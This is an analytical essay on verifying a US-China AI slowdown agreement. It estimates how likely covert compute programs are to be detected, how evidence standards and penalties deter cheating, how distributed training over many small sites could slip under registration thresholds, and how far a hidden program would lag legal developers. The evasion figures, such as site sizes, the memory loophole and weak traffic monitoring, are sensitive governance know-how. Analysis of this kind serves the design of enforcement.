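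The same two numbers would make a large difference in a search for data centers. If inspectors chose at random from a list of 50 suspicious sites that included one covert facility, and never visited a site twice, seven visits a year would give them a 42% chance of reaching it within three years. Three visits a year would give them an 18% chance. Good evidence would let them choose better than at random, but a high rate of false alarms would lengthen the list.

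More inspections would help, but they could also expose a country's secrets. Soviet officials worried that inspectors would spy. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other side's weaknesses. AI may make this problem worse. Better analysis would let inspectors detect more from the same records, but also infer more that they have no right to know, and governments might respond by sharing less.

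Officials can lower the standard of proof instead. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Alperovitch, a cybersecurity specialist, argued for doing this in American chip export controls. Criminal prosecution is slow and needs strong evidence. Civil penalties need less evidence and come in a wider range, so the government could fine a company that it could not convict. An AI agreement could use a similar scale. A weak suspicion would lead to questions and a stronger one to an inspection. Refusing to admit inspectors would itself be a breach, so the accuser would not have to prove what was inside the building.

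Lowering the standard of evidence also leads to punishing more innocent countries, as Iraq's experience before the 2003 war suggests. Mild, reversible penalties are easier to justify on weak evidence than severe ones, but they do less to deter a country determined to cheat.

The standard of evidence required for a response can matter more than any improvement in sensors. If only a third of detections produce strong enough evidence, a program of 100,000 H100e has an 18% chance of drawing a response within three years, compared with a 45% chance of raising suspicion. The size limit for the developer that accepts a 50% risk then rises from 130,000 to about 980,000 H100e.

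### A response the developer fears

Even convincing proof deters nobody if nothing happens afterward. If q is the chance that a discovery brings a serious response, cheating fails to pay only when

chance of detection × q × cost of the response > expected gain.

Suppose a government would lose four times as much from a response as it would gain from the program. If detection is certain to bring a response, the government accepts a detection risk of up to 25%, which limits the program to 30,000 H100e over three years. If the probability of a response, q, is one half, it accepts a risk of up to 50% and the limit rises to 130,000 H100e. If q is a quarter or less, even certain detection would not deter it, so detection risk sets no size limit.

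Chip export controls show that detecting a violation does not always stop it. In June 2026, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described Commerce Department guidance that let firms that had bought controlled computing equipment without a license keep operating it until further notice. These firms could therefore use the chips even if the purchase was discovered. Three months later, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reported that restricted chips were still reaching China, and examined the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny.

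A treaty partner would have stronger tools, and Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. Otherwise they would have to negotiate the penalty during a crisis, when the accused country could dispute the evidence and its friends could delay. An advance agreement does not guarantee enforcement, but it makes inaction more obvious.

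Trade restrictions are one possible source of pressure. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes that the United States be ready to threaten them to bring China into a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. A government could use the same threat against a member that cheated. But trade restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them, so the threat is more believable against a program of a million H100e than against one of 10,000. China would also need a comparable threat against the United States, or the size limit would apply only to China.

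The collapse of the agreement is also a penalty, but it would hurt some countries more than others. A country that is behind in AI gains a lot from a rule that holds the leader back, and would lose that protection if other countries discovered its covert program. The leading country might be glad to return to open competition, so deterring it would depend mostly on other penalties.

### How much computing a state could hide

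The most specific public estimate of hidden computing comes from the AI Futures Project's work on *AI 2040*. The group assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the scenario's 2029 deal, and that both the Chinese effort and American enforcement are competent. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

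Members of the group have also given several single figures. One is a median of about 0.5% of the world's computing, and another is a median of 1.5 million H100e. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert program has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The table puts these figures on a common scale, and its last column applies the illustrative detection rates from the first table.

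| Figure | Hidden computing | Share of 200 million H100e | Illustrative chance of detection within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 200,000 H100e | 0.1% | 58% |
| Covert program in the scenario | 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 76% |
| Median, as a share | 1 million H100e | 0.5% | 88% |
| Median, as a quantity | 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 93% |
| High end of the range | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% | 97% |

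The two medians agree if the world's stock has reached 300 million H100e when the deal starts. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, the stock would reach that level about four months into 2029. The medians could also differ because they come from different versions of the group's model. The figure of 500,000 describes a single scenario and need not match either median. It equals 0.5% of the computing used for AI research in that scenario, and AI research uses about half of the total.

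All these figures describe how much compute a state could gather, not how much it could safely run for years. The group treats diversion, later detection and technical progress as separate steps, so its median of 1.5 million H100e does not account for the chance that the program is discovered after the deal begins. One member thinks a 500,000 H100e program would very likely be discovered by 2040 even without better lie detectors or other new technology, but is more confident of discovery with them. The illustrative rates also give a 99% chance of discovery over ten years.

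Two descriptions of the plan express the same confidence in different units. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners expect to locate 98.5% of China's chips, not of the world's. The remaining 1.5% would match the median of 0.5% of world computing only if China owned a third of the total, and it had roughly a tenth at the end of 2025. The 98.5% may instead loosely restate the top of the range, since hiding 1.4% of the world's computing would leave 98.6% in view. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, write that about 99% of the world's AI computing is in large data centers that owners could declare. This does not show that every owner would declare them.

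### Why the estimate is so much larger than one hidden building

The group's median is at least ten times the 10,000 to 100,000 H100e at which a single concealed facility becomes hard to hide. Much of the difference comes from the date, because the world's stock grows about tenfold by 2029 in the scenario and the hidden amount grows with it. The group's range of 0.1% to 1.4% would be only about 20,000 to 280,000 H100e if applied to the 20.2 million in the world at the end of 2025, and its median share would be 100,000.

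If Epoch AI's trend of 3.3-fold growth per year continued through 2028, the world would have more than 700 million H100e, and the same shares would come to between 700,000 and 10 million H100e. The share is more useful for comparing a covert program with its legal rivals. An inspector looking for buildings has to consider the absolute amount, although newer chips will need less power per H100e.

The two estimates also measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten rated the chance of noticing one facility, while the AI Futures Project estimated a country's total hidden stock of chips, which could be spread over many sites. Some of those chips might also be in storage when the deal begins, where they would give off no heat.

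The standard of proof also differs. A classifier that flags a building in a satellite image only gives analysts a reason to look again. The AI Futures Project used a standard of unambiguous evidence, so its range includes amounts of diversion that American officials might strongly suspect. If officials acted on weaker evidence, such as enough to demand an inspection, China could presumably divert less without being challenged, and its covert program would be smaller.

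The estimate still rests on judgment. Larsen thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably, and wants to know whether governments or private organizations could do anything soon to make covert programs much less viable. Better records of chip sales are an obvious candidate, because the estimate assumes China would have a year to divert chips before treaty inspectors arrive.

### Whether either government would try

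Some people think the size limit would rarely matter because neither superpower would want a covert program. One commenter in an online discussion of the plan argued that there would be enough political will for such a deal only if both governments were truly afraid of AI. The commenter had in mind a stricter deal, in which the powers also dismantle the advanced chip industry. In that world, the commenter thought spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a covert program, and expected bombing to follow.

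Another participant replied that fear only changes where governments set the cap. Two frightened governments will agree on a low cap, but each could still gain power over the other by going somewhat above it. The counterargument was that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when breaking them would benefit them.

The disagreement depends largely on what a government believes lies just above the cap. A government that expects the next step to be a catastrophe for everyone, itself included, has nothing to gain from exceeding the cap, but one that believes the danger starts much further up does expect to gain. Because the strictest proposals deliberately set cautious caps, a government could convince itself that a modest breach would be both safe and useful.

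Daley argues that mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead would last, because each then gains more from early warning than from surprise. If a large enough lead would bring permanent dominance, the leading country has little reason to accept monitoring, and a country that has accepted it has a strong reason to cheat.

The AI Futures Project puts the covert program's chance of victory in its scenario below 10%, because the program must both stay hidden and advance fast enough. The group concludes that the attempt would not be worth making, but that also depends on how much the government would lose if it failed. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the attempt is still worth making if the prize is worth more than nine times the loss from failure. A government that expected permanent dominance from success and a few years of sanctions from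 failure might decide that it is.

One reader of the group's blog objected that China would win either way, because the deal would slow American progress even if the covert program failed. That gives China a better reason to sign the deal than to cheat on it, since China would get the slowdown by complying and could lose it if the covert program were discovered.

In a democracy, public opinion might also discourage cheating. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. An American president would have trouble explaining to those voters why the government had secretly been building more advanced AI.

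One member of the AI Futures Project puts the overall risk from covert programs higher than the figure for that single scenario. This member gives about a 20% chance that a covert program overtakes the legal developers, or comes close enough to force their governments to react, and a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. The two risks are connected because governments that suspect each other of cheating have less reason to stay in a deal.

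A government may also cheat because it doubts its rival's honesty. It may want a small covert program as insurance, so that it would not have to start from nothing if the deal collapsed. Since this program would not need to overtake anyone, it could stay far below the size limit, where the risk of detection deters cheating least.

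## Whether spreading the work over many small sites raises the limit

A hundred sites with 1,000 H100e each have as much computing as one campus with 100,000. The campus is hard to hide, but each small site could be mistaken for a supermarket. If a developer could train one model across all the small sites, the largest building it could hide would no longer limit the size of its program. The only remaining limits would be the risk that someone notices missing chips and the risk that someone who knows about the program talks.

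Companies are interested in training across several sites because it could help them get enough power, not because it hides the work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that draws 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. Each of those sites would be enormous and easy to photograph, so splitting a run hides it only if each site is small. Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralized training, which pools computers contributed by a community. They warn that both make training harder to detect. A covert program would use its own clusters, but most public experiments have relied on contributors' computers.

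### How distant sites train one model

In ordinary training, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model, and each group trains its copy on different data. After every batch, the groups average the adjustments they calculated so that the copies stay identical. This requires very fast connections between the groups. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years.

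Sites can send each other less data by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average their changes and start the next round from the same updated model. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites sent a five-hundredth as much data as they would have by exchanging after every step, and the model was only slightly worse. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges the model piece by piece while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. Developers can also compress the changes by rounding and sending only the largest ones, and saving the remainder for later rounds.

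These savings make the model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them doesn't fully match training in one place. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. Epoch AI notes that if every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data center.

Memory is another constraint. Each site normally holds a full copy of the model, so a small site can train only a fairly small model. A developer can instead divide the model's layers among several sites, but they then have to pass intermediate results to one another at every step.

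### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed training run over the internet. The model has 72 billion weights and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At about six operations per weight per token, the run took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the level at which the strictest proposed ban would begin.

Up to 20 sites at a time trained Covenant-72B, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, for a total of about 400 H100e. They trained for 20 minutes, spent 70 seconds exchanging updates to the model, and repeated the cycle. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem a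 bit old-fashioned in 2026.

Other experiments tested harder conditions at smaller scale. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained models of up to 9 billion weights on eight groups of chips that did not wait for one another. The models performed as well as conventionally trained ones, and training continued when simulated failures removed some of the chips. The method also worked with a mixture of chip types. A covert program that used it could use older chips and keep training after losing a site.

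In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a test in which 48 individual chips in five American data centers trained one model of 100 billion weights, with the layers divided among them. They ran about 65% as fast as chips in one place. The developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At that pace, reaching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about five and a half years.

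At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the leading models. They were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubted they would catch up this decade. It thought the techniques would probably work at that scale, but that independent networks would have more trouble gathering enough chips. A government that already had a hidden stock of chips would not have that problem.

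### MIRI's simulation of a dispersed program

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a cheat could use distributed training to break the agreement proposed by MIRI researchers. Rahman reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator that extends their results to larger networks. MIRI summarized the study in April 2026, and the full report followed in May.

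In the simulation, the cheating developer keeps each site at or below 16 H100e, the level above which Scher and colleagues would require registration. The sites have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and can train for about two years. At current rates of progress, runs longer than about four and a half months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. A treaty that slowed progress would make longer runs worthwhile.

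The table gives the cheapest arrangement that Rahman found for several amounts of computing. The first column allows for the losses from working at separate sites. The last column also allows for the limited size of the model, and shows how much computing a single well-run data center would need to produce an equally good model.

| Training computing | Sites | Total chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one data center |
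|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 H100e | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 540 H100e | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | 1,600 H100e | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 9,900 H100e | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,000 H100e | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A developer can break the strictest ban cheaply, but using tiny sites to go far beyond it is very wasteful. Between the second row and the last, the cost rises about 120-fold while the equivalent computing triples. Much of the waste comes from the lack of memory. In the last row, the developer trains a model on about 51 times as much data as would be most efficient for its size. Rahman thinks the last column overstates the harm from moderate overtraining, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterward,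 but that objection doesn't cover overtraining by a factor of 51.

The study also found a gap in the proposed rule, which measured only a cluster's speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are together slightly slower than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as the H100s. An unregistered site could therefore train a much larger model than the rule's drafters had intended. Linking such sites to train a model was already illegal, but an owner whose site was discovered could deny that it was part of a network.

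MIRI's amendment requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This reduces the largest model that one unregistered site can hold from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. According to the April summary, the amendment nearly doubles the cost of evasion and forces a cheater to use five times as many sites. The full report also gives a figure of about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality, but estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost only about 50% more.

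The amendment does not affect some of the runs in the table, because the cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use sites with 16 H100s, which have exactly the permitted memory. A lower limit would affect these runs, but it would also bring more legitimate users under the rule. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory.

All these results involve a lot of extrapolation. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model with no more than 16 billion weights, but the simulator applies them to up to 250 times as many copies. It also assumes that the cheat has enough good training data. Rahman is confident that distributed training can cross the proposed thresholds, but much less sure of the precise figures above 10^26 FLOP.

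### Risk per site and number of sites

Dividing a program makes each building less conspicuous but gives searchers more buildings to find. If a program has N sites, each with a detection rate of r per year, and the discovery of any one exposes the whole program, the total rate is

N × r.

Splitting the program reduces this total only if r falls by a larger factor than N rises.

The illustrative detection rates used earlier for buildings were 0.07 per year at 100,000 H100e and 0.01 per year at 10,000. Replacing one large building with ten smaller ones therefore makes each building one-seventh as likely to be found in a given year, but raises the total rate from 0.07 to 0.10. The chance that a search for buildings exposes the program within three years rises from 19% to 26%.

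Smaller sites might still be safer. The next table shows how low the risk at each site would have to be for the total to stay at 0.07.

| Number of sites | Size of each | Break-even detection rate per site, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 H100e | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10,000 H100e | 0.007 |
| 100 | 1,000 H100e | 0.0007, or 1 in 1,400 |
| 6,250 | 16 H100e | 0.000011, or 1 in 90,000 |

A site of 1,000 H100e might well meet this standard if satellites were the only danger, but some risks hardly depend on size. A small site can catch fire, be burgled or make an electrician suspicious. If such incidents exposed one site in a thousand each year, a hundred sites would add 0.1 detections per year to the total rate, which is more than the original building's entire risk. With 6,250 sites, someone would discover one this way about every two months.

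Dispersal also tends to raise the risk of detection through leaks and missing chips. Workers have to install and maintain equipment at every site. If one technician could look after ten sites, the 4,706 sites in Rahman's largest example would need about 470 technicians. With the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a leak per person used earlier, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of them exposed the program within two years. Dispersed training also takes more hardware, about three times as much by cost for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so more chips would be missing from the official count.

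The formula overstates the risk if inspectors can find one site without finding the others. If c is the chance that one discovery leads to the rest, inspectors uncover the whole program at a rate of N × r × c. With ten buildings of 10,000 H100e, splitting would protect the whole program if c were below 70%. Discovery of one building would still expose a violation, because 10,000 unregistered H100e are enough to break the agreement. The government would lose a tenth of its chips and might be able to continue training with the rest. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation, not one at a time.

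Inspectors who found a site of 16 H100e would have to prove that it was connected to the others, since owning that many chips is legal. Internet traffic would probably not help them, because most of it is encrypted and the sites would exchange less data than an average American household connection can carry. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very ineffective and considers financial records more promising, because somebody has to buy the hardware and rent the premises.

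### Would a dispersed program stay secret?

The April summary concluded that such an operation was highly unlikely to stay secret because of early chip registration, whistleblowers and inspections. It also assumed a network of tens of thousands of sites, whereas the networks in the full report's results range from two sites to 4,706. A handful of people could run two sites with a total of 32 H100s, and whistleblowers or random inspections would probably not expose them, so the summary's conclusion can apply only to much larger operations.

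Detection risk also limits companies more than governments. Rahman rates both whistleblower programs and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups. Against states, Rahman rates the registry as medium and whistleblower programs as low. Inspections and the memory limit are rated medium against both. The full report argues that these measures together would make covert networks detectable, but acknowledges that no single measure would defeat a determined state. MIRI's *Summary* (July 2026) describes the costs of evasion as unappealing but not prohibitive.

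Much therefore depends on the registry, which would have to be nearly complete. Dispersal does not reduce the number of chips missing from it. If inspectors located 98.5% of the end-2025 stock, they would still miss four times as much computing as the largest network in the table needs. They would have to locate more than 99.6% to leave less than that network needs. The missing chips would probably belong to many different owners, which makes the inspectors' task somewhat easier. No registry is likely to be complete enough to rule out a network of 540 H100e, the amount needed for 10^25 FLOP.

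Chips that reported their own location would close much of this gap, but owners cannot add that function to most of the chips already in use. A state that hid a large stock before registration began could therefore gain from dispersal, especially with sites much larger than 16 H100e, because larger sites hold bigger models and fewer of them are needed. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a hundred sites of 1,000 H100e each would do the work of about 40,000 H100e in one place, a loss of about 60%. The state might accept that loss to avoid building a campus that satellites could photograph. A developer that had not hidden its chips in time would gain little, because splitting up a program does not make new chips easier to obtain.

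## How far the size limit holds capability below the legal frontier

Governments would care less about how many chips a covert program had hidden than about how capable an AI it could train with them. The number of chips determines the size of the program's largest possible training run. Comparing that run with what legal developers can do gives a rough estimate of how many years the program lags behind them. This estimate assumes that the program trains its model from scratch. A program that already has the weights of a leading model is in a much stronger position.

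### The largest hidden run

The size of a training run is

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed × seconds.

An H100e can perform 10^15 operations per second, but chips in a large run often have to wait for data from one another. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that the chips reach 40% of peak speed. At that rate, each H100e contributes 4 × 10^21 FLOP over 10^7 seconds (about four months).

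| Hidden program | Four-month run | Time to pass 10^24 FLOP | Time to pass 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 500,000 H100e | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 83 minutes | 2 months |

A single building becomes hard to spot if it holds fewer than about 10,000 H100e. A program with 10,000 H100e would break the strictest proposed ban in three days but would need eight years to break the loosest.

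A four-month run on 10,000 H100e would use about twice as much computing as GPT-4 did. One on 100,000 would match xAI's Grok 3, which used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and was the largest known run when Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025. If the largest runs have grown fourfold each year since Grok 3 came out that February, the largest at the end of 2026 used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This extrapolation suggests that 500,000 hidden H100e could train a model with nearly half the computing of the largest current ones.

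Legal developers will keep advancing before an agreement, though. Berg and Ho calculate that an open American crash program, funded at the Apollo program's peak share of national income, could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, a hundred times the largest run in the table. Part of the difference comes from less precise arithmetic, which doubles chip speed and which a covert program could also use.

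### From computing to years

To turn a gap in computing into a gap in time, analysts use effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that the effective compute behind the best legal models grows by a factor of g each year. Then t years ago it was smaller by a factor of g^t. A covert program with the same methods but R times less computing can match the legal frontier of the time when g^t equaled R. Solving for t gives

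lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the covert program has 500,000 H100-equivalents and legal developers use about 100 million for AI research, so R, the ratio of legal to covert compute, is 200. With tenfold yearly growth, the covert program lags the legal frontier by ln(200) ÷ ln(10), or 2.3 years.

Tenfold yearly growth is close to measured rates. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Epoch AI's estimates from early 2025, which were threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and 4.6-fold in computing. Multiplied together, these give 13.8-fold growth, which shortens the lag to 2.0 years. Replacing the 4.6 with 3.3, the growth in the world's stock of AI chips, gives 9.9-fold growth. Progress may have sped up since then because AI now does a growing share of AI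 research, so the table includes a hypothetical thirtyfold rate.

| Hidden program | Legal computing is larger by | Lag at 10-fold growth | Lag at 13.8-fold growth | Lag at 30-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10,000 times | 4.0 years | 3.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 1,000 times | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 200 times | 2.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
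| 1.5 million H100e | 67 times | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |

The lag changes slowly with size. At tenfold annual growth, a program has to become ten times larger to catch up by one year. The lag is therefore easier to estimate than the size limit, since a tenfold error in the limit shifts the lag by only a year. Better enforcement also has a modest effect on capability. Forcing a program down from 100,000 H100e to 10,000 would set it back by about one more year. Splitting a program among a hundred small sites, which wastes about 60% of its computing, would set it back by about five months.

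A program can far exceed the limit set by a strict ban and still produce a worse model than existing ones that remain legal to use. The four-month run on 10,000 H100e uses forty times a limit of 10^24 FLOP. But it is less than a hundredth of the extrapolated size of the largest run of 2026, which puts its model about two years behind the best models of that year.

The 2.3-year lag is measured against all 100 million H100e of legal computing, but these belong to many developers, and no single training run would use them all. If the leading developer had a quarter of them, R would be 50 and the lag 1.7 years. The pooled figure makes more sense where developers share their research, because each then benefits from the others' experiments.

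The formula also assumes that the covert program uses the best current methods. If its methods were a year out of date, it would get a third as much from each chip, and the lag would rise from 2.3 to 2.8 years. If they were two years out of date, the lag would be 3.3 years.

These lags are measured in years of progress at the normal pace. If governments slowed legal AI development to half that pace, legal developers would need 4.6 calendar years to make 2.3 years of normal progress.

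### Experiments, synthetic data and copies

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most computing at AI companies goes to experiments rather than final training runs. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which have far fewer chips than the American leaders, also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

CSIS reports that training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 weaker chips of the same generation. If that is right, the 20,000 stronger chips alone could have completed the run in six days. The small amount of compute used in the final run was therefore a poor guide to what the company needed to develop the model.

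If a covert program and its legal rivals divide their chips among these tasks in the same proportions, the ratio of their computing power on each task stays the same, and so does the lag. A small program falls further behind when a task takes a fixed amount of computation, whatever the program's size. One such task is producing synthetic data, which is text generated by one model to train another. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third of what training takes. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights at a time, and the chips reach a tenth of peak speed because they often wait for memory. Generating ten trillion tokens would then take 23 days on 10,000 H100e, but 11 hours on 500,000 H100e.

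Experiments can have a minimum useful size too. A method that works in a small test may fail in a large run, so developers test it at increasing scales. Epoch AI points out that some of the best ideas, including the transformer design behind modern language models, save more computing power in larger runs. A small program might test such an idea and see little benefit.

Overheads of this kind would have to be very large to change the lag much. A program that lost half its chips to them would fall less than four months further behind at tenfold annual growth. Slower discovery could set it back further, but the formula leaves that out.

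A shortage of computing power may also make researchers more inventive. In testimony to a House committee, Chan says Chinese companies have turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they cannot match American computing power. Epoch AI notes that a risky idea costs less to try on a small run than on a huge one. But it doubts that companies with fewer chips innovate faster overall, since the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which have plenty of chips.

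### How close developers with fewer chips have stayed

The main evidence against a long lag is that developers with much less computing power than the leaders have stayed within months of them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies offer only as a service. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests.

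On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Earlier leading open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind at release.

Other measures put the gap higher. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months in hacking ability. It also reports a gap of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly, where the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found gaps of four and five months on 70 short hacking tasks, smaller than in its 2025 evaluations. AISI tested different models on different tasks, so its results don't necessarily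 conflict with Epoch AI's.

Public benchmarks may make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. All these comparisons also use closed models that were available to customers, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

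The last column of this table turns each lag back into a gap in computing, assuming tenfold yearly growth and equally good methods.

| Source | Comparison | Lag | Equivalent gap in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall score, December 2026 | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, overall score, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models, short hacking tasks | 4 and 5 months | 2.2 and 2.6 times |
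| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 times |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, overall score since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | 3.8 times |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 4.6 to 6.8 times |

The actual computing gap was probably larger than most of these. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. For a tenfold gap, the formula gives a lag of one year, but the measured lags are two to nine months shorter. The followers may get more out of each chip than the leaders do, the tests may not capture part of the gap, or some followers may have more chips than those two companies.

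Having many AI chips does not guarantee a leading model. Amazon owns one of the largest stocks in the world, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon may, however, have used only a small part of its computing on Ergo.

These developers are a weak test for a covert program, because they had perhaps a tenth of the leaders' computing and a covert program would have a two-hundredth. Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, is a rough check at the other extreme. It used about a ten-thousandth of the computing of the extrapolated largest run of 2026, which implies a lag of four years under the formula. On a broad test of knowledge, it did about as well as a Meta model from 2023 that was already behind the best of its time. This roughly fits the formula, but it is only one model and one test.

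A model that lags behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users received the fixes. Keeping a covert program two years behind the legal frontier protects the world from the newest abilities, but not from those the frontier had two years earlier.

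### What helps followers, and what a covert program might lack

Followers stay close partly because ideas spread. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, an academic team came fairly close to reproducing it from limited public information. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

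Even where research stays public, as in the AI Futures Project's managed slowdown, a covert program would lack know-how that spreads poorly, such as large collections of practice tasks for training. Under a full halt with a ban on research, it would have to make almost every new discovery itself. Its researchers could not trade ideas at conferences or hire people from a legal rival without risking exposure.

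Followers can also learn from the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation needs little text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens from R1 to improve smaller models, and MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion from Claude.

Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The benefit shrinks as the model being trained gets smaller. On AIME, a difficult mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests but worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

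A fourfold saving from distillation would reduce the lag of a 500,000 H100e program from 2.3 to 1.7 years. Legal providers could make distillation harder by restricting their best models to known customers, but they could not prevent it entirely, since anyone can run an open-weight model in private. However, distillation mainly helps a developer catch up with an existing model. To get ahead of the legal frontier, a covert program would need to make progress that it could not distill from any legal model.

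Existing followers also have the advantage of access to chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) attributes the strong position of Chinese companies to talent, smuggled chips, data centers abroad, and distillation. It argues that shutting off these sources of chips and model outputs might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these companies and has supported tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

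The formula provides a partial check on Anthropic's range. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If computing power grows tenfold a year, that gap alone produces a lag of about 12 months, the bottom of the range. A lag of 24 months would require a hundredfold gap, or an 11-fold gap combined with Chinese methods that were only a ninth as efficient.

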